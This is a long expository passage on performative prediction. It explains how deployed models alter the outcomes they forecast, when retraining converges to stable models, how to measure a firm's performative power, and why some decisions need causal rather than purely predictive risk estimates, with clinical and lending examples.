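Calibration is more informative than the AUC here. A model is calibrated if its estimates match the observed rates, for example if 40% of patients with a survival estimate of 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive under the new policy, which shows that something has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has made no difference to outcomes, because for each group either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect. But poor calibration doesn't show whether outcomes improved, since the model that prevented heart attacks is also poorly calibrated after deployment.

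Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated these results for a range of plausible treatment effects, without using patient data. They found that deploying a harmful model could raise its AUC by more than 0.1, even if the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The problem can therefore arise with ordinary treatments, but the calculations don't show how many hospitals have it.

Doctors do, however, withhold treatment from some patients with a poor outlook. They use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to spare such patients treatment they expect to be futile. If a group of patients has done badly because its past care was poor, an accurate model will predict that the group will do badly again. Withholding an effective treatment from them because of that prediction would continue the neglect.

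Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical models was mostly about predictive performance. They recommend a trial that randomly chooses which doctors get the model, then compares the two groups' patient outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

### When is a reaction likely?

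A prediction can change an outcome only if someone sees it or acts on it and the outcome depends on people's decisions. This can be so even when the model's inputs come from nature. A forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain, but it may keep people away from the beach, so anyone who uses the weather to predict ice-cream sales has to allow for the forecast as well as the rain.

Grunberg and Modigliani called a prediction private if it has no effect on events. The attendant's guess about the car park is an example. A bank's secret credit score isn't private in this sense, because the bank uses it to refuse loans and set interest rates. The score changes customers' finances even if they never learn it exists.

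Secrecy makes a rule harder to game. In the Kenyan experiment, the standard rule performed worse once people knew how it worked. But this advantage may not last, because applicants can work out the rule by comparing notes, and a lender may not notice until it has made many bad loans. Secrecy also denies an explanation to people with a legitimate interest in knowing why they were refused.

How far people will go to change an input depends on how hard or expensive it is to change and how much they stand to gain. In the lending example, an applicant would pay for up to 10 points because a loan was worth $100 and each point cost $10. If the loan were worth only $5, nobody would buy even one point. A model's user can therefore check how hard each input would be to change or misreport, and how much a better score would be worth. Sending more texts is easy, while getting other people to ring more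 often takes some persuasion. People can't change their age, though they can sometimes lie about it.

The deployer's reach matters too. If everyone at the concert uses the same navigation app, its advice can block a road, but an app with a handful of users can send them all the same way without affecting traffic. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this reach. It starts with a population of participants U, a set F of actions the firm could take, such as changes to its algorithm, and a way of measuring distance between data points. Performative power is

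P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where z(u) is the data for participant u as things stand, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. In words, it is the largest average change that the firm could cause. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, which covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.)

Suppose a navigation app can get half of its users to take another road, and the distance is 1 for a driver who changes road and 0 for one who doesn't. The app's performative power over all drivers is 0.3 if 60% of them use it and 0.05 if 10% do. An investigator who measures the effect of a single change to the algorithm gets a lower bound on performative power, because another change might have a larger effect.

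In a theoretical model of strategic classification, competition reduces a firm's power to change people's behavior. Suppose a lender offers a loan worth $100 to an applicant, who can raise their score for $10 a point. If another lender offers a loan worth $70, the first loan is worth only $30 more, and the applicant will pay for 3 points instead of 10. Competition between two firms with identical services can reduce each firm's power to zero, under assumptions that include customers always choosing the better offer. A firm that can tailor its decisions to each person has more power, because it can push each of them as far as they are willing to go.

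A firm with power can also make its predictions more accurate by making people more predictable. A video platform might learn viewers' tastes better, or it might reward creators for making similar videos every week, which would make each video's audience size easier to forecast. Both would reduce its errors, but only the first would show that it understood its viewers better. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering people.

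Measurements of power in actual use are still scarce. In a randomised experiment that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a browser extension rearranged people's search results. Consistently moving the top result down the page reduced its clicks by up to 66%. They use this figure to estimate how much of a website's traffic from search engines Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of this traffic comes through Google, that 70% of Google's share arrives while the site is one of the top two results, and that the average effect is 80% of the measured maximum. The result is

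0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%.

The 66% comes from an experiment, but the other numbers are assumptions for the sake of illustration.

How much influence a deployed model has also depends on which population one considers. If many lenders buy the same credit score, each may have little power over borrowers, while the company that calculates the score has a great deal. A small cancer clinic has almost no influence on national survival rates. But if its doctors always follow a model's advice, the model determines the treatment of every patient whose outcome the clinic later uses to evaluate the model.

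## Can retraining keep a model accurate when its use changes the data?

If a clinic's survival rates have changed because it followed a model, it can train a new model on the new rates. Organisations commonly retrain when a model's accuracy falls, whatever the reason. But deploying the new model may change the data again, so each retraining could make another necessary.

The newspaper that forecasts crowding at the beach car park could retrain by printing last Saturday's figure each week. It would start with 80%, the figure when no forecast is printed. The following forecasts would be 32%, 61%, 44%, 54%, 48% and so on, approaching 50%, the only forecast that comes true. Retraining reaches this forecast even if the editor doesn't know how drivers respond.

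Retraining doesn't always keep a model accurate. If each point of forecast crowding kept away twice as many drivers, lowering actual crowding by 1.2 points, the newspaper's forecast would alternate between 80% and 0% indefinitely. A forecast of about 36% would be correct, but retraining would not reach it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this process. It starts from the distribution map, a function D that gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model m. In the car park example, D turns a forecast p into the outcome 0.8 − 0.6p. The map can also describe gaming, where people change their inputs. The theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, which may be false if people take months to learn how a model works.

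Repeated retraining means choosing each new model to fit the data that the last one produced:

m_{t+1} = the m that minimises E_{z ~ D(m_t)}[loss(z; m)]

where z is a case and the loss measures the model's error on it.

### A stable model need not be the best one

A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data does not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is judged on the data it would produce if deployed. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic applies to a video platform.

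Suppose half of the platform's videos are short clips and half are lectures. If the platform predicted 50% for every video, viewers would finish 65% of the clips and 35% of the lectures. But the platform promotes videos it expects people to finish. Suppose this raises the share finished by a quarter of a point for each percentage point the prediction is above 50%, and lowers it by the same amount for each point below. The table shows the predictions for clips. The prediction for lectures is always 100% minus the prediction for clips.

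| Prediction for clips | Clips actually finished | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 0.250 |
| 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| 70% (stable) | 70% | 0.210 |
| 80% (optimal) | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal model predicts 80% when the true figure is 72.5%. It still has the lowest error because the extra promotion makes viewers' behaviour more predictable. If the platform retrained this model, the next one would predict 72.5%, and further retraining would bring the prediction back to 70%.

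Checking whether a model is stable is fairly easy. The platform collects data while the model is in use and fits the best new model it can to those data. If the new model does no better on them, the original is stable. Finding the optimal model is much harder, because data collected under one model don't show what data another would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to doubt it, even if a better model exists.

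### When does retraining settle down?

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions.

- **Limited sensitivity.** A small change to the model must have a small effect on the data. If two models differ by an amount |m − m′|, the distance between D(m) and D(m′) is at most s|m − m′|. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the cases in one distribution to turn it into the other.
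- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as one adjusts the model. Changing a case by one unit must change this slope by at most L.
- **Strong convexity.** Plotted against the model's parameters, the loss must be shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. A flat-bottomed bowl would not do.

If sL/c is less than 1, there is exactly one stable model m*, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

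|m_t − m*| ≤ (sL/c)^t |m_0 − m*|.

If two deployed models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most s, so the slopes of the loss on the two datasets differ by at most sL. Because the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature c, changing its slope by sL moves its lowest point, which is the retrained model, by at most sL/c. This is less than one unit, so the two retrained models are closer together than the original two. Each further round of retraining shrinks the difference again, so all starting points lead to the same model.

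For the car park, with squared error as the loss, s is 0.6 and both L and c are 2, so the ratio is 0.6. Ten rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size. With a ratio of 0.95, the same reduction could take 90 rounds.

Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is not met. For example, suppose a model is a single number between −1 and 1, the outcome is a small fraction of that number, and the loss is the model multiplied by the outcome. This loss has no curvature. The best model is −1 whenever the outcome is positive and 1 whenever it is negative, so retraining jumps between the two forever, even if the outcome reacts only weakly to the model.

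The theory also shows that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Ks/c, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal if using it hardly changes the data.

These theorems describe an idealised process in which every round supplies unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated the retraining of a credit-scoring model. They used a real dataset of borrowers, but assumed a rule for how applicants would change features such as their number of open credit lines. Such a simulation can check the mathematics but not how real applicants would behave.

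Evidence from deployed systems casts some doubt on the first condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin public schools that found a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off schools use to decide who gets extra help. A tiny change in a prediction can move a student across such a cut-off, and no value of s allows for the resulting jump. The jumps may average out in a large population, as with drivers who tolerate different amounts of crowding, so the problem is worst when many people have nearly the same prediction. The Wisconsin finding is evidence that predictions affect outcomes, but it doesn't show whether retraining on those outcomes would converge.

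### A weak signal under strong feedback

The theorem gives no guarantee if people react strongly to a model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case by assuming that part of the outcome does not depend on the model:

average outcome = α × signal + β × deployed prediction.

In his example, the outcome is how long people watch a video, and the signal might be the video's quality. The prediction affects the outcome because the platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch for longer. The number β is the strength of this feedback. If the platform retrains with squared error, each new prediction equals the average outcome under the previous prediction.

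The table shows what happens if α is 0.2 and the first predictions are all zero. Every figure is a multiple of the signal. We can measure the signal relative to an average video, so it may be negative. The last column adds a penalty, explained below.

| Round | β = 0.8 | β = 1.5 | β = 1.5 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.95 | 0.231 |
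| Final prediction | 1.0 | grows without limit | 0.4 |
| Final outcome | 1.0 | grows without limit | 0.8 |

With β = 0.8, the predictions approach α/(1 − β) = 1.0 times the signal, and so does the outcome. The final model is perfectly accurate on average, but the outcome is five times what it would be without a prediction.

With β = 1.5, every increase in the prediction raises the outcome by even more, so retraining diverges. The formula α/(1 − β) still has a value, −0.4, and a model that predicted −0.4 times the signal would be stable. Despite being stable, it would rank the videos exactly backwards, predicting that the best would be watched least, and the platform would make this come true by hiding them.

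To stop the divergence, the platform can add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. Developers usually add such penalties to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but here the penalty weakens the feedback. The update becomes

new prediction = (α × signal + β × old prediction)/(1 + δ)

which converges whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 0.4 times the signal while the outcome is 0.8 times the signal. The ranking of the videos is right, but every prediction is half what it should be. This is good enough for choosing which video to show first, but not for selling advertisers a stated number of viewing hours.

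If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking for any positive β, unless the first predictions were exactly opposite to the signal. Recovery takes longer when the feedback is stronger.

Both methods can get the ranking wrong if the feedback differs between videos. Suppose the signal adds 0.3 to the outcome of video A and 0.2 to that of video B, but β is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, perhaps because B has a more tempting title. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for A and 0.2/0.2 = 1.0 for B, so the worse video ranks well above the better one. A penalty of δ = 1 gives both videos about 0.17, and only a larger penalty puts A first. Hardt gives the formulas for feedback that varies between videos and notes that the result may no longer be proportional to the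 signal.

Convergence can also be slow. Hardt writes that if clicks depend 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. With β = 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 99% of it takes 44 rounds, or nearly four years of monthly retraining. Differences in β of a few hundredths between items would also badly distort the final predictions, because these scale with 1/(1 − β), which doubles from 10 to 20 when β rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

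The same mathematics applies to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If each round's training text is 10% fresh, high-quality text and 90% output from the latest model, the gap between the model and the fresh text shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about seven. If the developer also keeps all the text from earlier rounds, the gap still closes, but halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Hardt's results are all theorems, and he reports no experiments.

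### Measuring the feedback, and why drift gets in the way

A platform that knows β can skip most of the retraining, and in Hardt's model it can calculate β from two updates. With β = 0.8, the predictions go from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.36. The second change divided by the first is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, which is β. (With a penalty, β is this ratio multiplied by 1 + δ.) The platform can then calculate that the signal contributes 0.2 and that the stable prediction is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1.0. This works even if retraining would diverge, although for β above 1 the stable model has the reversed ranking.

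The calculation works only if the signal and β stay the same for both updates. Suppose viewers become keener on good videos between the two rounds, so that α rises from 0.2 to 0.24. The second update then gives 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.4 instead of 0.36. Both updates now change the model by 0.2, so the platform would conclude that β is 1. The formula has no solution when β is 1, so the platform would wrongly think that no stable model exists. The correct answer is now 0.24/0.2 = 1.2.

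The platform can't tell from one sequence of models how much of a change in viewing came from its predictions and how much from viewers' changing tastes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats each round's data as a mixture of a reaction to the model and outside drift. The platform could separate the two effects by showing different predictions to two randomly chosen groups in the same week. Both groups would experience the same drift, so any difference in their viewing would come from the predictions.

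Hardt shows that retraining still has some value in an environment that keeps drifting. If |β| always stays below 1 + δ by some margin, the influence of the first model fades. But retraining may not approach any fixed model. If tastes change with the seasons, for example, the predictions eventually repeat the same cycle every year, and each new model reflects the tastes of the previous round.

Limited data cause a similar problem. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that developers generally don't know how strong the feedback is in applications and have to estimate it. Its experiments use partly simulated data and a task of routing requests between language models. When developers retrain repeatedly, an estimation error in one model affects the data for the next, and such errors matter most when the feedback is strong. In the example without drift, estimating β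 as 0.85 instead of 0.8 would raise the calculated stable prediction from 1.0 to 1.33.

### Learning the world or moving it

A new model can have a low loss after deployment for two reasons. It may fit the existing data well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or its use may change the data in a way that makes them easier to predict, which they call steering. Let Loss(m, D) be the average loss of model m on data D. If the old model's data are D(old), then

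Loss(m, D(m)) = Loss(m, D(old)) + [Loss(m, D(m)) − Loss(m, D(old))].

The first term measures learning and the bracket measures steering. Suppose the video platform replaces the stable model, which predicts 70% for clips, with the optimal one, which predicts 80%. On the old data, the new model's error is 0.220, worse than the stable model's 0.210. After deployment, its error falls to 0.205. The new model predicts viewers' old behaviour less accurately, so its whole advantage comes from steering.

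The platform can calculate this split because it has data from before and after the switch, provided nothing else changed in between. Accuracy after deployment gives only the total. In Hardt's model, predictions of 1.0 times the signal match the average outcomes both when α = 1 and β = 0 and when α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. Without any predictions, the videos would have had the same audience in the first case and a fifth of it in the second. No measure of accuracy under the deployed model can distinguish the two cases, however many viewers the platform observes, because the predictions and the average outcomes are the same in both.

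Retraining can remove the warning sign that a model is harmful. In the earlier radiotherapy example, after the centre stopped treating patients with fast-growing tumours, the model's poor calibration for them was the only sign that something had changed. A retrained model would predict their new survival rate of 20%, the centre would still withhold treatment, and 20% would survive. The extra deaths would continue even though the new model was stable and perfectly calibrated.

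### Stability with no limits on how people react

If the data react strongly enough to break the 2020 condition, a stable model may still exist, but finding it can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the ratio sL/c is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for this and doubt that one exists.

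If a small change in a model's predictions can make the data jump, there may be no stable model. In the free bus example, a forecast of at least 60% leaves the car park 30% full, and any lower forecast leaves it 80% full, so no forecast is correct. A newspaper that printed last Saturday's figure as its forecast would alternate between 80% and 30% and be wrong by 50 points every week.

Suppose the newspaper instead prints the average of all past Saturdays. Its forecasts will be 80%, 55%, 63%, 55%, 60% and so on, converging on 60%. In the long run the bus runs on two Saturdays in five. No single number would have had a lower mean squared error over all those Saturdays than 60%, so the newspaper has no reason to switch to a different number.

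Farina and Perdomo generalise this result by allowing an organisation to use a mixture of models, picking one at random for each case. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that, whatever the distribution map, one can build a stable mixture from the models that a no-regret algorithm produces. Over many rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm becomes almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm, but retraining only on the latest data may not be.

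The proof works because the guarantees of no-regret algorithms hold even when an opponent sees each model before choosing the next data. People's reactions to a model can't be worse for it than that opponent's choices, so the guarantees hold however strongly or abruptly people react.

But this kind of stability guarantees very little accuracy. The newspaper's forecast of about 60% is wrong by 30 points on days with a bus and by 20 points on the others, and it is stable only because every other fixed forecast would have done worse across all those days. A lender might also find a mixture hard to defend, since two identical applicants could get different decisions.

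The number of deployments is another obstacle, because putting a new model into use can cost far more than collecting data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), also by Farina and Perdomo, gives the example of a social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They describe a procedure that finds a stable mixture in roughly

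d × log(1/ε)

deployments, where d is the number of parameters in the model and ε is how far from perfect stability the user will accept. With 20 parameters and an ε of 0.01, that is about 92 deployments if we ignore constants and smaller factors. By the same rough count, the earlier method could need 1/ε², or 10,000, for losses that are convex but not strongly so. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no procedure can do much better in the worst case when ε is small. Even so, 92 deployments could take that platform several years, and a model with thousands of parameters would be out of reach.

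If sL/c is at most 1, the user can average the parameters of the models in this procedure's mixture to get a single stable model. Randomness is therefore needed only when the reaction is strong or abrupt. These theorems assume that the distribution map does not change over time.

### When outcomes are known only for accepted cases

The retraining described so far uses outcomes for everyone. But a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns a diagnosis only for the patients it tests. Researchers call such data selective labels.

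Suppose a lender accepts any group with an estimated repayment rate of at least 50%. In one group 70% would repay, but by bad luck only 4 of the first 10 borrowers did. The lender now estimates 40% and rejects the whole group. It gets no further outcomes from that group, so the estimate stays at 40% however often the lender retrains the model.

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a single round of retraining on accepted cases can move a model as far as its parameters allow from the one that complete data would give. In their proof, the population doesn't react to the model. Every applicant has a good outcome, but the model is so simple that it can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. With complete data, the best model scores both groups equally because the second group is nine times as large. But once a model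 slightly favours the first group, only that group's good outcomes are visible, and retraining raises that group's score as far as possible.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assigning each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities. If the probability can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between applicants, and an accepted applicant one unit away has a 60% chance of repaying, then the rejected applicant's chance lies between 45% and 75%. The lender trains on actual outcomes for accepted applicants and on the worst-case loss within these ranges for rejected ones. The researchers prove that if the 2020 conditions hold, the resulting models end up within a limited distance of the stable model. This distance shrinks if the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the ranges.

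They tested the method in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The starting credit scores came from real data, but the researchers wrote the rule for how decisions changed people's scores. The method came closer to the stable model than training on accepted applicants alone did, and its loss almost matched that of a lender who could see every outcome. The method also tolerated some error in the assumed limit of 15 points. Setting the limit 50% too high increased the average distance from the stable model from 0.21 to 0.28, but the loss stayed at 0.336.

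However, a lender with a strict cut-off can't learn this limit from accepted applicants alone, because their records don't show how quickly repayment declines among applicants below the cut-off. For one of their tests, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A real lender could do the same, but it would have to lend to some applicants who score below its cut-off.

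## When is a prediction enough, and when is a causal estimate needed?

Accepting a few applicants at random costs a lender money but provides information that its ordinary records don't contain. Whether the lender needs that information depends on the decision the prediction will inform. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) explain this in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

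Suppose carrying an umbrella costs $1 in inconvenience and getting soaked would cost $5. The umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 20%, no matter how the forecaster estimated that chance. Now suppose a rain dance costs $1,000 and rain would be worth $50,000 to local farmers. The dance is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of rain by more than 2 percentage points, and a forecast of 10% or 90% doesn't show whether it would.

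Let a be the action, Y the outcome and π(a, Y) the payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues split the effect of the action on the payoff into two terms:

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The term ∂π/∂a is what the action would add to the payoff if the outcome stayed the same. This can depend on what the outcome is, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so calculating the term requires a prediction of Y. The other term multiplies the value of a change in the outcome by ∂Y/∂a, the action's effect on the outcome, which requires causal inference to estimate. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂a is zero and a prediction is enough. A rain dance has no benefit unless it changes the weather, so deciding whether to do one requires an estimate of ∂Y/∂a.

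If a prediction is enough, the coefficients in the model needn't be causal, or even unbiased. Suppose a regression estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. A forecaster would probably predict better by shrinking the second towards zero, because using the full 4 would probably add more error than it removes.

### Which joint replacements come too late?

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to hip and knee replacements. About 500,000 people on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, have one of these operations each year. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who will die soon afterwards. The researchers took the records of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, fitted a model to two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. Its inputs were 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims.

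They predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, when 4.2% of patients died. They left out the first month because the operation itself may have caused some of those deaths, and including them would have made the operation's effect on survival part of the problem again. Among the 1% of patients whom the model ranked as riskiest, 43.5% died in that period according to the paper's table, though its text gives 56%. Among the riskiest 10%, 24% died.

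The researchers then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible people, starting with those at median risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to patients who would have longer to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Better predictions would improve that ratio, but someone would still have to decide what ratio is acceptable.

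The calculation assumes that the riskiest patients needed the operation no more than others did. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections didn't vary significantly with predicted risk. The simulation also predicted the replacement patients' risk from data on people whom surgeons had agreed to operate on. If surgeons had turned some of the replacements away for looking frail, in ways that insurance claims don't record, the model would underestimate their risk.

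### How often does an action leave the outcome alone?

Most of what schools, courts and hospitals do is meant to change outcomes. *Lost in Translation* (2022), which examines machine learning in education, objects that even the joint-replacement example leaves out how people act on the prediction. Showing doctors the score might make them overconfident or give patients less choice.

The same kind of prediction can also lead to an action that needs a causal estimate. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* presents another model of death within a year of joint replacement, with an AUC of 0.76. It finds a higher risk among patients with poor kidney function, anaemia or low levels of albumin, a blood protein, and recommends improving the health of older patients with these problems before operating. But if low albumin predicts death only because it is a sign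 of serious illness, raising albumin might not prevent any deaths.

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) proves, in a simple theoretical model, that predicting outcomes never leads to the most valuable choice of actions unless a single action is decisive for improving the outcome. Suppose a school correctly predicts that a pupil will fail. The pupil may need glasses, a tutor or a bus pass, and the prediction doesn't show which. An eye test could be more useful to the school, even if it predicted failure much less accurately.

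Some actions nearly always have their intended effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes work in Los Angeles County to predict who will become homeless and offer those people money. If a large payment nearly always prevents homelessness, the county only has to find the people who would lose their homes without it. Similarly, jailing a defendant before trial prevents them from missing court or committing a crime outside jail, so the judge only needs to predict what they would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues) estimated that an algorithm making such predictions could reduce both crime and the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail.

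Where an action helps some people much more than others, ranking people by risk can direct it to those who would benefit less. Liu and colleagues discuss an American programme that predicted which unemployed people would use up their benefits and required those at high risk to attend training and other services. A study found that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency may still choose to help the people at highest risk because they are the worst off, but it should present that as a moral reason, not as a claim that the money does the most good there.

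Even when a prediction is enough, the agency needs to know each person's risk without the action. Ordinary records may not show this, because the people in them received whatever help was usual at the time.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to identify as many pneumonia patients as possible who could safely be treated at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable for those with mild cases. Using data on 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals, they trained models by eight methods on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. Of the roughly 30% of patients the models rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died, compared with about 11% of all patients.

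The plan to send those 30% home assumed that a patient who was unlikely to die in hospital would also have been unlikely to die at home, as *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out. Every patient in the data had been treated in hospital, so the data could not show whether this was true.

The assumption was false for people with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the project's methods produced a readable rule linking asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than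 average.

Asthmatic patients did die less often under existing practice. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, 11% of other patients die when treated on ordinary wards, and 30% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home. A health service estimating next year's hospital deaths is right to use the 5%. But a hospital that uses it to decide whom to send home will start with the asthmatic patients, and six times as many of them will die. Testing the model on held-out data wouldn't reveal the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those data were also treated in intensive care.

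Using only causal features would not have prevented this mistake. Asthma did affect survival in these hospitals, because doctors gave patients with asthma intensive care. Sending those patients home removes that care and so changes how asthma affects survival, just as better drains weaken the link between rain and skidding.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard equation that gives each input a weight. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. Removing the asthma input could have corrected that problem, but nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, a network might classify them as safe to send home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern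 too, but the researchers could see its weight and change it.

In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of model to the 14,199 cases. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so an expert can inspect each part. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also did so for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care. The researchers suggest that experts delete or redraw such curves.

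A readable model helps experts find the problem, but deleting the asthma curve doesn't tell them the risk for a patient treated at home. Without it, the model gives an asthmatic patient the hospital risk of an otherwise similar patient. If the researchers retrain the model, another input, such as wheezing, may take over part of the pattern. An expert who redraws the curve to show a higher risk has to get the size of the increase from another source, because the data include nobody treated at home.

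The records also contain each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, which is more than a doctor knows when deciding whether to admit someone. Cooper and colleagues wanted their models carefully validated before use, preferably in randomised trials.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment policy

A hospital deciding whether to admit a patient with pneumonia needs two predictions, the patient's risk of death if treated at home and the risk if treated in hospital. Van Geloven and colleagues call these "predictions under interventions". These predictions require causal assumptions about the treatment, but not a causal model of everything that affects the patient.

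Let Y(a) be the outcome a person would have under treatment a, where a is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. There are then three quantities that a user might want:

- P(Y = 1 | X), the risk under whatever care people in the training data received
- P(Y(a) = 1 | X), the risk if everyone with inputs X receives treatment a
- P(Y(1) = 1 | X) − P(Y(0) = 1 | X), the effect of the treatment on the risk.

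The developer also has to specify exactly what the model predicts. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) includes the treatment options, the outcome and the time horizon in this definition. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) writes the risk as Pr(Tᵃ < τ | X), the probability that an event happens before time τ under strategy a. The strategy might be never to start a treatment, or to start now and continue.

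A heart-disease model from New Zealand shows why the first two quantities can differ. For a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure medication and has certain test results, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues think this is probably because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, led people to take the medication and also raised their risk.

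We can reproduce the two predictions with made-up numbers. Suppose 1,000 people have the same inputs as this woman, and half of them have had high blood pressure before.

| Earlier high blood pressure | On medication | Risk | Not on medication | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 400 | 13% | 100 | 16% |
| No | 100 | 3% | 400 | 6% |
| All | 500 | 11% | 500 | 8% |

The medication lowers the risk by 3 percentage points in both groups. People on it are at higher risk overall only because most of them have had high blood pressure before. To predict the risk under a stated policy, we have to give each group its share of the whole population, whichever treatment its members chose:

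P(Y(a) = 1 | X) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | a, X, c) × P(c | X)

where c is the person's history of high blood pressure. If nobody took the medication, the risk would be 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 6% = 11%. If everybody took it, the risk would be 0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 3% = 8%. These are the model's two figures the other way round. A model that ignored the medication would predict 9.5%, the average under current prescribing.

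The formula assumes no unmeasured confounding, which means that X and c together must include everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors also prescribe according to how ill a patient looks, and nobody records this, the answer will be wrong and the data won't show it. The developer therefore needs to record confounders in the training data, even if the finished model doesn't use them as inputs.

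Every kind of person must also have had some chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called overlap. The treatment in the records must be the same as the one now offered, and one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome.

Nobody in the pneumonia data stayed at home, so the data fail the overlap requirement completely. Adding records of people treated at home would help, but doctors probably sent home the patients who looked well, which would reintroduce confounding. A randomised trial would avoid both problems, but Caruana considers it unethical to collect such data on people with asthma. A trial would have to be limited to patients for whom doctors don't know whether home or hospital is better.

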